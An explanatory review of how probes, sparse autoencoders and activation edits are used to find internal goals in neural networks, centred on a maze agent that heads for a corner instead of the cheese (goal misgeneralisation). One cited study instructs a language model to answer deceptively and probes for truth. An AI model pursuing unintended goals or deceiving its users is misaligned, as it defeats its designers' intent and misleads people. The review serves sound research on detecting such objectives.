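# Validating interpretability methods when no ground truth exists for internal representations

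## What probes and sparse autoencoders measure, and what there is to check them against

Interpretability research studies what neural networks compute internally, partly to find out what an artificial agent is pursuing by examining its network as well as its behaviour. Two families of methods are used for this. A supervised probe predicts a property that a researcher has named and labelled in advance, such as the position of an object. A sparse autoencoder uses no labels and breaks the network's internal values down into a large set of recurring patterns, which a person then tries to name. Both methods produce an answer for almost any network, but nobody has an independent record of what the network represents to check that answer against. Researchers therefore rely on indirect checks, each of which rules out some errors but not others.

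### Policy networks and internal objectives

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and a training procedure adjusts the agent so that rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. In most current agents, a neural network called the policy network maps the agent's observations to actions. The network computes many intermediate values, called activations. Networks that process images often arrange these in channels, which are two-dimensional maps whose positions tend to correspond to positions in the image. The reward is used only during training, and the finished policy network contains no line of code that specifies a goal.

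Suppose that a network controls a mouse in a maze with a piece of cheese and a red gem. The activations may carry information about the position of both objects because both appear in the picture. Activations represent the cheese as the target only if they carry its position and also help to select the actions that take the mouse there. The criterion that selects actions is a third thing, the rule or quantity that determines which path the mouse takes.

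Researchers who work on maze agents have built on this last idea to give an initial definition of an internal objective as the criterion by which an agent's action-selection mechanism picks actions that bring about a target outcome. In a thermostat, the criterion is the stored value of the desired temperature, and in a chess program that searches through possible moves, it is the function that scores positions. The definition is deliberately loose because a network may select actions through explicit search, a set of heuristics or some mixture. In an unfamiliar maze, the criterion has to use the target's current position, so researchers start by looking for activations that track positions. But finding the cheese's position in the activations does not show whether the agent's objective is to reach the cheese or to avoid it, since both require that position. The difference matters in cases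 of goal misgeneralisation, where an agent in new situations competently pursues a goal other than the one its designers meant the reward to teach.

### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio introduced the linear classifier probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), as a tool for studying the role of individual layers. The researcher freezes the network, runs it on many inputs and records the vector of activations h at one layer. Each vector receives a label, for instance the square of the maze that holds the cheese. The probe then computes a score, or logit, for every possible label k:

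logit_k = w_k · h + b_k

The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and training adjusts the weights w_k and offsets b_k to make the correct labels as probable as possible. For a maze of 25 by 25 squares, with one label per square, the probe has 625 weight vectors. If the label is continuous, such as a distance, the probe uses linear regression instead. The policy network does not change during this training.

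A researcher who uses a probe of this kind assumes that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the information, and that they have thought of the right property to look for. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) counts the second assumption among the method's inherent limits, because a probe can only confirm or disconfirm properties that someone considered relevant beforehand. He also shows that a probe's score depends not only on the network but also on the type of probe, the data used to train the network and the data used to train the probe.

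### The sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders are based on the linear representation hypothesis, a conjecture about how networks store information. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) gives a strong version, in which each activation vector is approximately a sum of a few feature directions drawn from a much larger shared dictionary. The dictionary can hold more features than the layer has dimensions because the network gives features overlapping directions, which is called superposition. A single dimension then usually mixes several features, so inspecting dimensions one at a time gives a confused picture.

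The autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. From an activation vector h with n entries it computes a longer vector f with m entries, and from f it rebuilds the original:

f = ReLU(W_enc(h − b) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f gives the strength of one latent, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction in activation space. Training minimises the reconstruction error, the squared distance between h and ĥ, plus a penalty λ Σ|f_j| on the total strength of the latents. The penalty pushes most entries of f to zero, and λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity. The columns of W_dec must have length one; otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the columns, without making f sparser.

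This procedure uses no labels, but it assumes that the network's variables are directions that combine by addition, with few of them active at once. A quantity that is present in every frame, such as the remaining distance to the target, may not fit this assumption well. Human judgement is also still needed afterwards to decide what a latent stands for. Makelov and colleagues score a proposed interpretation by precision (how often the named property holds when the latent is active) and recall (how often the latent is active when the property holds). They note that some interpretation always gets a perfect score, because "the inputs on which this latent is active" is itself a property. A useful interpretation must also be simple, and simplicity is much harder to formalise.

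### Why there is no ground truth

The designer of a game knows the reward function, the rules and the position of every object in every frame, which is enough to label the training data for a probe. But the designer doesn't know which variables the network learned to compute, because training selected the weights for their effect on reward, and many different internal arrangements can produce the same behaviour. The labels describe the environment correctly, but researchers still have to investigate whether anything in the network corresponds to them.

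Sparse autoencoders are even harder to check than probes. Makelov and colleagues observe that nobody can compare the learned features with the true ones, since researchers train the autoencoder to find the true ones. Researchers use substitute measures instead, but none establishes that the learned features are the true ones. Low reconstruction error shows that the latents jointly preserve the activations, but a simple copy of the activations would do so perfectly. Sparsity shows that the penalty worked, and readable latents show that a person can describe the inputs that activate them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that reconstruction loss is easy to optimise and that improving it need not improve understanding. They propose performance on practical tasks as further evidence, and autoencoders have had mixed results on such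 tasks.

A more radical doubt is whether a network's internals contain any fact about its goal for a method to recover. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that different mechanisms can realise the same goal, and that the environment partly determines what a goal is. For example, a mouse may search for cheese while registering only something yellow. It is also unclear how specifically to describe a goal, since "cheese", "this piece of cheese" and "an end to hunger" can all fit the same behaviour. To support their argument, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two synthetic classification tasks, then used linear and non-linear classifiers to try to identify each network's task from its raw weights. Both kinds of classifier performed at chance.

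That experiment is less relevant to ordinary probing than it may seem, because it compares weights across separately trained networks, whereas a probe usually works on the activations of one network, whose directions stay fixed from input to input. Rajcic and Søgaard also allow that the choice of classifier might explain the failure. Their conceptual point is harder to dismiss. They cite neuroscience experiments in which mice encode their progress through a task and can reach the goal without explicitly representing it. An agent that worked this way could be entirely competent, and a sound method would still find no stored goal.

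### Information in the activations and information in the input

When a probe predicts the cheese's position from a middle layer, it is tempting to conclude that the network has gained information about the cheese. It cannot have gained any. Where the activations h are a function of the input X, the data processing inequality states that, for any label Y,

I(h; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. If the picture shows the cheese, it already contains the cheese's position, and later layers cannot add to that information. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applies this argument to BERT, a language model. If every sentence produces distinct activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so someone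 using a perfect probe would learn about the language but nothing about the model.

When an agent has memory, its activations also depend on earlier observations, so X has to stand for the whole history of what the agent has observed and done. If the cheese was visible ten steps ago and a wall now hides it, the activations may well contain more information about its position than the current frame does, but no more than the history does.

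What varies from layer to layer is how easily a given kind of predictor can get at the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a definition. An encrypted message and its decrypted text carry the same mutual information with the sender's plans, yet only the second is of use to a reader without the key. Their measure therefore fixes in advance a set V of permitted predictors, for example all linear ones. The remaining uncertainty about Y is the lowest average log-loss that any predictor in V can reach, and usable information is the reduction that comes from seeing X:

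H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V, the set of allowed predictors, contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed variance, it is the R² of linear regression multiplied by the variance of the label. Usable information can rise from one layer to the next, which Xu and colleagues describe as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) states more carefully that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

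Researchers disagree about what this implies for the choice of probe. Pimentel and colleagues hold that a researcher should always use the most accurate probe, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of mutual information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reply in *Conditional probing* that estimating mutual information is not the purpose of probing. A table that assigned each sentence its own integer would preserve all the information but be useless. Their view seems the better guide for work on agents, because the later layers of a policy network are also limited in what they can extract from the earlier layers. But those later layers are not linear, so a linear probe can miss information that the rest of the network extracts easily, and its failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent.

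### Baselines and control tasks

Whether a probe accuracy of 87.8 per cent, Belinkov's example, is impressive or trivial depends on what a suitable comparison would have scored. The simplest comparison is a classifier that always gives the most common label. Testing on held-out data, which played no part in training the probe, guards against plain memorisation. For agents, the data must be split by maze or by episode, because neighbouring frames of one episode are nearly identical. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that estimates of usable information also assume that the held-out data come from the same distribution as the training data. Training a probe on ordinary mazes and testing it on altered ones instead measures whether the same readout still works on the altered mazes.

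The raw-observation baseline follows from the data processing inequality. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on the agent's input X and subtracts its score from that of the probe trained on h, giving Perf(h) − Perf(X). A positive difference indicates that the network has made the property more accessible. If the agent has memory, the comparison is fair only when the baseline also receives the history. With a single frame as the baseline's input, the difference could be positive merely because the network remembered earlier frames.

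Subtracting a baseline's score can also understate what a representation encodes. Hewitt and colleagues describe a representation that encodes part of speech only where the word's identity doesn't determine it. This representation would score below a baseline that encodes the word's identity, even though it contains exactly the information the baseline lacks. They propose conditional probing, which gives the baseline X to both probes and the representation h to only one, then measures Perf([X; h]) − Perf([X; 0]). In the language model ELMo, with the input-layer word vectors as the baseline, subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the apparent decline between the layers.

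A random-network baseline applies the same method to a network of the same design with untrained weights. Belinkov reports several studies in which probes could decode a considerable amount even from random features. This is unsurprising in a convolutional network, whose layout keeps neighbouring parts of an image together whatever the weights are. The baseline measures the effect of all training, which may include training the researcher isn't studying. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, probed networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A probe of one network predicted verb tense with 82.5 per cent accuracy when the network started from pretrained word vectors, and 61.4 per cent when the vectors started at random. Much of the tense information the probe found had therefore come from the pretrained vectors, before training on the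 task began.

Control tasks address another worry, that the probe has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag out of 45 and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Such a mapping has no linguistic content, and a probe can only learn it word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

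| Probe on ELMo's first contextual layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are indistinguishable on the real task, but the second probe's result on the control task shows that it could have reached a high score largely by memorising. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The first layer had higher accuracy than the second (97.2 to 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 to 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe on that layer with both tasks.

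Pimentel and colleagues criticise the selectivity measure, asking why a probe should be penalised for being good at memorisation and pointing out that a lookup table is the ideal solution to the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the premise that random labels cannot be present in the representation. Its own probing method reached 74.5 per cent on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although a separate test had ranked it the most selective. Voita and Titov offer an alternative in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They count the bits needed to transmit the labels given the representation, including those needed to specify the probe, and report that this method does not require the same tuning of the probe.

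Control tasks need adapting for agents because a maze has no vocabulary. Belinkov found it unclear how to extend them beyond properties of single words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows one way. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Because states from early in the chain succeed more often, a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Against the second control, selectivity was positive for all 50 probes at the main layers, averaging 0.284 and 0.263 for the two models. In a maze, the time step or the mouse's square could serve as the position.

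### Interventions

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. Even if that is right, the network may not use a property that a probe can decode. Ravichander and colleagues showed this by training networks on sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent for a network of the same design trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Chance was 50 per cent.

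To find out whether a network uses what a probe can decode, researchers change the activations while the network runs and observe whether its behaviour changes as predicted. They can do this in several ways. Ablation sets activations to zero or to their average, or removes a direction from them by projection. Resampling replaces activations with those from another input, which keeps the replacements within the range of values the network really produces. Steering adds a vector, or sets chosen activations by hand, to change behaviour in a particular way.

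The same operations can test an autoencoder. Makelov and colleagues replace the activations with their reconstructions and measure how much performance survives. In a second test, they replace each reconstruction with the average one, leave the reconstruction error in place, and measure how much performance is lost. Neither test requires interpreting the latents. They also insist on counting the size of an edit, because replacing the entire activation vector is a trivial way to control a network.

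Results from interventions have not always agreed with results from probes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed linguistic properties from BERT's representations and found that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance for predicting words. Belinkov, however, describes an experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's gradients to adjust a language model's activations and improved its handling of subject–verb agreement, so the probe had found something that the model used.

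Interventions can also mislead. If the network stores a variable in two places, removing one copy may change nothing. An ablation may also produce activations that no real input would cause, and the resulting behaviour may reflect that damage more than the missing variable. For claims about goals, the precision of the prediction matters most. Deleting the information about walls would also keep the mouse from reaching the cheese, even though walls are not its goal. If a researcher moves the represented position of the cheese to an empty corner and the mouse then takes a sensible route there, that is much stronger evidence that the representation serves as a target.

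## What agreement or disagreement between the two methods would show

Suppose a researcher proposes that a maze agent is pursuing cheese, and tests the idea with a probe, a sparse autoencoder and an intervention. Each can succeed or fail, so there are eight possible outcomes. No single outcome settles the question, but each leaves different explanations open and calls for a different next experiment.

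### Three tests and eight outcomes

The probe passes if it decodes the proposed goal from the activations better than its baselines do. It can therefore fail by scoring badly, or by scoring well when a probe on the raw observation scores just as well.

The autoencoder passes if one of its latents tracks any of the candidate targets, even if it isn't the proposed one. This condition is looser because the researcher searches thousands of latents for the best match to several candidates, and some latent will match by luck. The match should therefore also hold on mazes not used in the search.

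The intervention succeeds if editing the activations sends the agent where the hypothesis predicts. The edit may use the probe's direction, an autoencoder latent or a whole group of channels, so it can succeed even when the probe and the autoencoder both fail.

| Probe | Autoencoder | Intervention | Explanations left open | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The network represents the goal and acts on it, or it represents something that usually coincides with the goal | Place the goal and its likely correlates independently, train a new probe and repeat the edit |
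| Yes | Yes | No | The policy ignores the information, a second copy compensates, or the edit was too weak | Edit all suspected copies together and record action probabilities as well as actions |
| Yes | No | Yes | The autoencoder missed a weak variable or split it among many latents | Train one probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction and another on its reconstruction error |
| Yes | No | No | The information is a by-product that the policy does not use, or the policy reads it from another layer | Replace the whole layer with activations from a maze where the goal is elsewhere |
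| No | Yes | Yes | The agent pursues a different target, or the probe cannot read the form in which the network stores the goal | Probe for the target that the latent tracks, then put the two targets in conflict |
| No | Yes | No | The latent responds to a visible object that plays no part in the choice, or the researcher has misnamed it | Test the latent's proposed meaning on new mazes that vary one object at a time |
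| No | No | Yes | The network stores the goal in a non-linear form, or a broad edit disturbed the agent in a way that happened to fit | Try a non-linear probe, narrow the edit and compare it with random edits of the same size |
| No | No | No | The layer holds no representation of the goal, or all three methods failed | Try other layers, and run the same procedure on a network with a known internal variable |

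When the probe fails but the intervention succeeds, the network may store the goal in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites a non-linear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. When only the probe succeeds, the property may be what *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls "leftover" information, which earlier layers computed but later layers never use.

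A failed probe alongside two successes is what we would expect from goal misgeneralisation. In *Introducing Project Telos*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues describe a similar case in their plan for testing agents on grids. An agent that keeps missing the expected goal may look incompetent but still encode its distance or direction to a different target. They also propose moving the goal and checking whether the encoded distance changes. If the distance doesn't change, simpler habits may explain the agent's successes.

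### A toy example with cheese and a corner

Three passes look like the best possible result, but they can occur when the network does not represent the proposed goal at all. Imagine a mouse at a fork that turns left (−1) or right (+1). Let g be the turn that leads to the cheese, and c the turn that leads to the top right corner of the maze. Both take each value equally often. In 90 per cent of the training mazes they are the same, because the designer usually put the cheese near that corner. The activation vector is

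h = c·u + slight noise

where u is a fixed direction of length one. The policy turns right if u · h is positive and left if it is negative, so this mouse heads for the corner. The cheese has no effect on h.

A linear probe trained to predict g learns the direction u, since nothing else in h varies with g. The probe is correct whenever the cheese and the corner lie the same way, so its accuracy is about 90 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The autoencoder also finds u, because almost all the variation in h lies along it. Its latent is active mostly when the cheese is on the right. The probe's weights and the latent's direction point almost exactly the same way (their cosine is close to 1). When the researcher reverses the component of h along u, the mouse turns the other way, as it would if u encoded the cheese.

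The raw-observation baseline can expose the mistake if a linear probe can read the correct turn from the pixels. The probe then scores close to 100 per cent, and the network's 90 looks like a loss of information. But in a maze with many possible layouts, the correct turn depends on the walls as well as the cheese, and a linear probe on the pixels may do little better than chance. The score of 90 then looks like evidence that the network has computed the correct turn.

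Placing the cheese and the corner independently removes the ambiguity. The old probe drops to 50 per cent, while a probe for c stays near 100. The researcher should also train a new probe for g on the new mazes, since the old one might have failed only because its readout did not transfer to them. In this network the new probe also scores 50 per cent, because h contains only information about the corner, which no longer predicts where the cheese is.

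The original mazes contain the same evidence if the researcher separates those where the cheese and the corner agree from those where they differ. The probe is correct in practically every maze in the first group and wrong in practically every maze in the second. A network that encoded the cheese with random errors would make mistakes in both groups. Conditional probing also works: if both probes receive c, adding h does not improve the prediction of g. But the researcher has to think of the corner first. Researchers faced the same choice between cheese and corner with a real maze agent, the subject of the next section.

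Now change the network so that it stores both directions:

h = c·u + g·v + slight noise

Here v is at right angles to u, and the policy still depends only on u. A probe decodes g almost perfectly, even when the cheese and the corner are independent, yet editing v has no effect. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an exact example with a network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its three hidden values are i + j, i + j + k and k. Probes can recover i + j and k perfectly from the first and third values, but only the second contributes to the output.

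An autoencoder can also fail to separate features in this second network. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that an autoencoder with fewer latents than there are true features merges correlated features. With one latent and no sparsity penalty, the best direction for the original mazes lies halfway between u and v and accounts for 90 per cent of the variance. Changing that latent moves the represented positions of the cheese and the corner together, so the mouse's response can't show which one it is following.

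### How an autoencoder can miss a real feature

An autoencoder may also fail to find a variable that the policy depends on. The simplest reason is the sparsity penalty. Suppose that one feature of size a is active, its latent already points in the right direction, and no other feature interferes. Training then chooses the latent's strength f to minimise

(a − f)² + λf, with f ≥ 0

The slope of this expression is zero where −2(a − f) + λ = 0, so the best strength is

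f = max(0, a − λ/2)

Every feature shrinks by λ/2, and a feature no larger than λ/2 disappears. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a = 1 and λ = 1, where the autoencoder reconstructs 1/2 instead of 1.

An autoencoder can lose a small feature and still score well on reconstruction. Suppose the activations have a total variance of 1, and the goal is a variable that takes the values +0.1 and −0.1 equally often. Its variance is 0.01, so an autoencoder that dropped only this variable would still explain 99 per cent of the variance. With a separate latent for each sign, the penalty removes the variable once λ reaches 0.2, while a feature of size 1 would keep nine tenths of its strength at that λ. The policy may still depend entirely on the variable, because it may use only the sign, or a later layer may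 multiply the small value by a large weight. A probe can also decode the variable well if the noise along its direction is small enough.

*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* tested for this shrinkage in Pythia-70m, a small language model. In every layer but the last, the reconstructed vectors were on average less than 90 per cent as long as the originals. According to the formula, shrinkage should not depend on how often a feature is active. In the experiment it did, and weak features that were often active shrank most. This is a concern for work on agents, because the direction of a target may be present in every frame and account for little of the variance. A partial repair described in the post is to retrain the decoder without the penalty, which lowers the reconstruction error by about 9 per cent. But this doesn't change which latents are active on which inputs, so it can't recover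 a feature whose latent never fires.

Some newer autoencoders avoid the shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use one calculation to decide whether a latent is active and another to set its strength, and penalise only the first. The TopK autoencoder in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) has no such penalty and keeps the k strongest latents on each input. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, compared it with the penalised kind on a small synthetic network by fixing which latents were active and then choosing the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. The strengths rose by 22.5 per cent on average in the penalised autoencoder and changed by only 0.05 per cent in the TopK one. The λ/2 calculation therefore does not apply to TopK, but a weak variable can still go missing because TopK drops every latent outside the k strongest.

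Makelov and colleagues observed a related failure, feature occlusion, in the language model GPT-2 Small. Their sentences mention two people, one of them twice, and the model has to continue with the other name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". One component of the model represents both names, and removing either name from it affects the answer to a similar degree. The autoencoders often had a latent for each of the 216 names as the correct answer, but never for more than 22 as the repeated name, even with 8,192 latents available. The vectors for the correct answer were only slightly longer than those for the repeated name. When Makelov and colleagues shortened them, more latents for the repeated name appeared, which suggests that relative size was at least part of the cause.

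Overlap between features causes another kind of miss. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found latents that seem to stand for a single concept but fail to fire on some inputs where it is present, because a more specific latent fires instead. For example, a latent for "cheese on the right" might not fire when a latent for "cheese in the top right corner" does. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reproduced the effect with artificial features that occur together, and found that it can arise even when the features only sometimes occur together, depending on the strength of the sparsity penalty. A researcher who relied on the general latent's recall would underestimate how well the network tracks the cheese.

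These failures are the reason to train probes on both the reconstruction and the reconstruction error when only the autoencoder fails. If a probe succeeds on the reconstruction, the latents together preserve the goal, but no single latent isolates it. If a probe succeeds only on the error, the autoencoder has dropped the goal.

### How an ablation can mislead

An intervention is the most direct of the three tests, but a negative result from one can be wrong. Suppose that the network holds two identical copies of the corner direction, a₁ = a₂ = c, and the mouse turns according to

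sign(a₁ + a₂)

If a researcher sets only a₁ or only a₂ to zero, the sum is still c and the mouse turns the same way. Someone who ablated the copies one at a time would conclude that the policy uses neither, although without both of them the sum is zero and the mouse has no basis for choosing. Resampling has a similar problem. If one copy comes from a maze where the corner lies the other way, the two values cancel, and the mouse is undecided instead of turning the other way. The researcher has to change both copies, or give one of them an exaggerated value, to reverse the turn.

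Recording only the final action makes this harder to notice. Removing one copy changes the sum from 2 to 1, or from −2 to −1. If the policy converts the sum into probabilities, its preference for the correct turn weakens even though the turn stays the same. For this reason, Makelov and colleagues measured both accuracy and the difference between the log-probabilities of the two names in GPT-2 Small. This difference can reveal components that contribute consistently without deciding the answer. It doesn't help if the second copy takes over only when the first is missing, because then only ablating both copies together reveals the dependence.

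Ablating a latent that is already at zero also has no effect. Bal's synthetic network compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well, and the true direction of each was known. In the better of two TopK autoencoders, each of the 22 had a latent whose direction matched it with a cosine of at least 0.90. Yet two of these latents, with cosines above 0.999, never fired in 500 samples that contained their feature. The network had stored each of these two features in the direction opposite to another feature's. The autoencoder had learned one latent for each opposing pair, and because a latent cannot be negative, it fired for only one feature of the pair. Ablating the latent had no effect on the other feature, but pushing in the direction opposite to the latent's still produced that feature strongly, with little effect on others.

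Left and right in the toy maze form a pair of this kind, because they lie in opposite directions along u. An autoencoder could encode "left" in its constant offset b and use one latent to add "right". Removing that latent would reverse the mouse's direction in mazes where the corner is on the right and have no effect in the others. A researcher should therefore check how often a latent fires before interpreting a null result, and should set its value by hand as well as removing it. Bal's evidence comes mainly from a network built to have known features. In a check of 83 concepts in GPT-2 Small, only seven had a closely matching latent, and one of those latents never fired for its concept.

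### When agreement counts as evidence

Bal notes that researchers usually judge whether an autoencoder has recovered a feature by the cosine similarity between a latent's direction and a known or probed direction. The silent latents show that even a nearly perfect match can be misleading. Being the nearest match is weaker evidence, because every direction has a nearest latent even if none is close. In GPT-2 Small, a few latents were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts.

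Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested how much such alignment reveals about behaviour. They used the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, instructed to answer factual questions deceptively, and a probe that separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. They ranked an autoencoder's 16,384 latents by alignment with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to small changes in each latent. The top 16 latents in each ranking had only two in common, compared with 0.02 expected by chance. The overlap stayed between 11 and 14 per cent for longer lists.

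They then removed sets of latents and counted how many answers changed. Removing latents that ranked highly on both lists changed 13 to 27 per cent of answers, depending on the size of the set. Removing equally large sets that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6 per cent, and removing random sets changed about 1 per cent. The probe had still found something relevant, since removing its whole direction changed 18.1 per cent of answers. The problem was matching that direction to latents by angle alone, which ignores how strongly each latent fires. Removing a set of 16 latents chosen by both angle and activation changed 17.6 per cent.

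Even the successful ablation does not establish what the latents represent. Removing 16 shared latents changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way, while accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. Tiwari and colleagues take the consistent direction as a sign that the latents causally control the answer, which seems right. But latents that merely favoured the word "True" could produce much the same pattern. The study also covers mainly one model, one layer and one task.

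Agreement between methods is most valuable when their errors are independent. Suppose each method would wrongly detect a cheese representation in 10 per cent of the networks that lack one. If the errors are independent, both methods are wrong in only 1 per cent of those networks. If the errors always have the same cause, both are wrong in 10 per cent, so adding the second method doesn't reduce the false detections. A probe and an autoencoder trained on the same activations from the same mazes are likely to share many errors. In the toy example, the correlation between cheese and corner causes errors in both. It also affects the intervention, because the researcher uses the same mazes to decide that u means "cheese" and bases the expected effect of the edit on that interpretation.

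Agreement still has some value, because the methods have different weaknesses. A probe can pick up a weak signal, whereas an autoencoder favours directions with a lot of variance. If both find the same direction, the probe has probably not just memorised its labels or picked up a minor leftover signal. Disagreement does not show that either method is wrong, since an autoencoder can miss a weak variable that a probe detects. A later section describes a comparison of both methods on a maze agent with four possible targets.

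Passing all three tests is much stronger evidence when the mazes vary the candidate targets independently. The intervention should then change the represented position of the cheese without changing that of the corner, and the mouse should follow the cheese even when the corner lies in the opposite direction. Together, these results support the claim that this layer represents the position of one target separately from the alternatives, and that the agent's route depends on it. They still rule out only the alternatives that someone thought to vary. If nothing but the cheese is ever yellow, a mouse that pursues anything yellow will also pass all three tests.

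## A maze agent trained to find cheese: probes, channels and a competing goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) describes networks trained to guide a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the researchers later put it elsewhere, some of the networks still took the mouse to the corner. Other researchers have since probed these networks, inspected their channels by eye and edited their activations. Their results show fairly clearly that the cheese's position is present in the middle of the network and affects the route, but provide much less evidence about the corner.

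### The agent and its behaviour

The mazes come from Procgen, a collection of games that generate new levels automatically. Each maze has up to 25 by 25 squares, with only one direct route between any two squares. The network receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image of the whole maze and has no memory of earlier steps. It has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters, and at each step it moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode.

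Langosco and colleagues trained a series of these networks, each with the cheese placed in a different region. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent ignored it anywhere else. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a substitute for the cheese until the region was quite large. Most later work uses the network trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares.

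Going to the corner would not have been enough for this network to succeed in training, because a mouse that stopped at the corner square would often have missed the cheese. The discussion under *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a 2023 post by Turner, Mini and colleagues, makes this point and concludes that the network learned several goals. The network at least had to learn to use the cheese's position once the mouse was near the corner, but training did not determine how it would respond to cheese elsewhere in the maze.

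*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), the paper that followed the post, measured how often the mouse reaches the cheese when the corner lies another way. The researchers ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and kept those with a decision square, a fork where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate. They also dropped mazes with the cheese in the region where it was placed during training, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these.

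They then predicted the outcome from three distances using a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. The distances were the straight-line distances from the cheese to the top right square and to the fork, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The regression was right in 82.4 per cent of held-out mazes. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4 per cent, so the regression made over a third fewer errors.

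All three weights were negative, so greater distances made the mouse less likely to go for the cheese. The distance between cheese and corner mattered most. Leaving it out reduced accuracy to 75.9 per cent, whereas leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner but, in another maze, won't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from it.

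Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues multiple goals and that the context determines which one it follows. The regression is compatible with that, but it would fit equally well if the network had a single attraction to cheese, which weakened with distance from the corner, and otherwise drifted up and to the right. They also suggest that the cheese attracts the mouse when it is close in the image, however long the path to it is. This claim is less secure because, when they repeated the regression on thirteen networks with training regions from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15, the weight on the straight-line distance from fork to cheese was zero in three and positive in one. The other two weights were negative in all thirteen.

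The pull towards the corner seems to be more than a preference for moving up. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) built a maze where the mouse could move up, but moving left brought it closer to its goal. The network chose left with 96 per cent probability. This was a single maze in a small, informal study, but it suggests that the network takes the walls into account.

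### Probing for the cheese, the mouse and a red gem

In 2023, researchers tested whether probes could reveal which object a maze network pursues. They reasoned that a network probably chooses its route in its middle and later layers, so they predicted that the cheese's position would be easier to decode from those layers in a network that pursues cheese than in two others of the same design. One of those two heads for the top right corner, and the other has random weights.

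The clearest scores came from convolutional probes, which apply the same small classifier at every position in a layer and have a chance score of 0.5. As predicted, the cheese network scored higher than both of the others in the middle and later layers.

In a second experiment, the researchers added a red gem to the mazes and probed the cheese network for the positions of the cheese, the mouse and the gem. They predicted high scores for the cheese and the mouse, since a route depends on both, and low scores for the gem. This prediction also held, and the gem's position was about as easy to decode from the cheese network as from the random one.

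The gem was harder than the cheese for a probe to locate in the raw picture, so poor visibility could explain part of this difference. But the mouse was harder still to locate there, and probes on the later layers located it easily. The network had made the mouse's position more accessible but not the gem's, as one would expect if training favoured the information that the policy needs.

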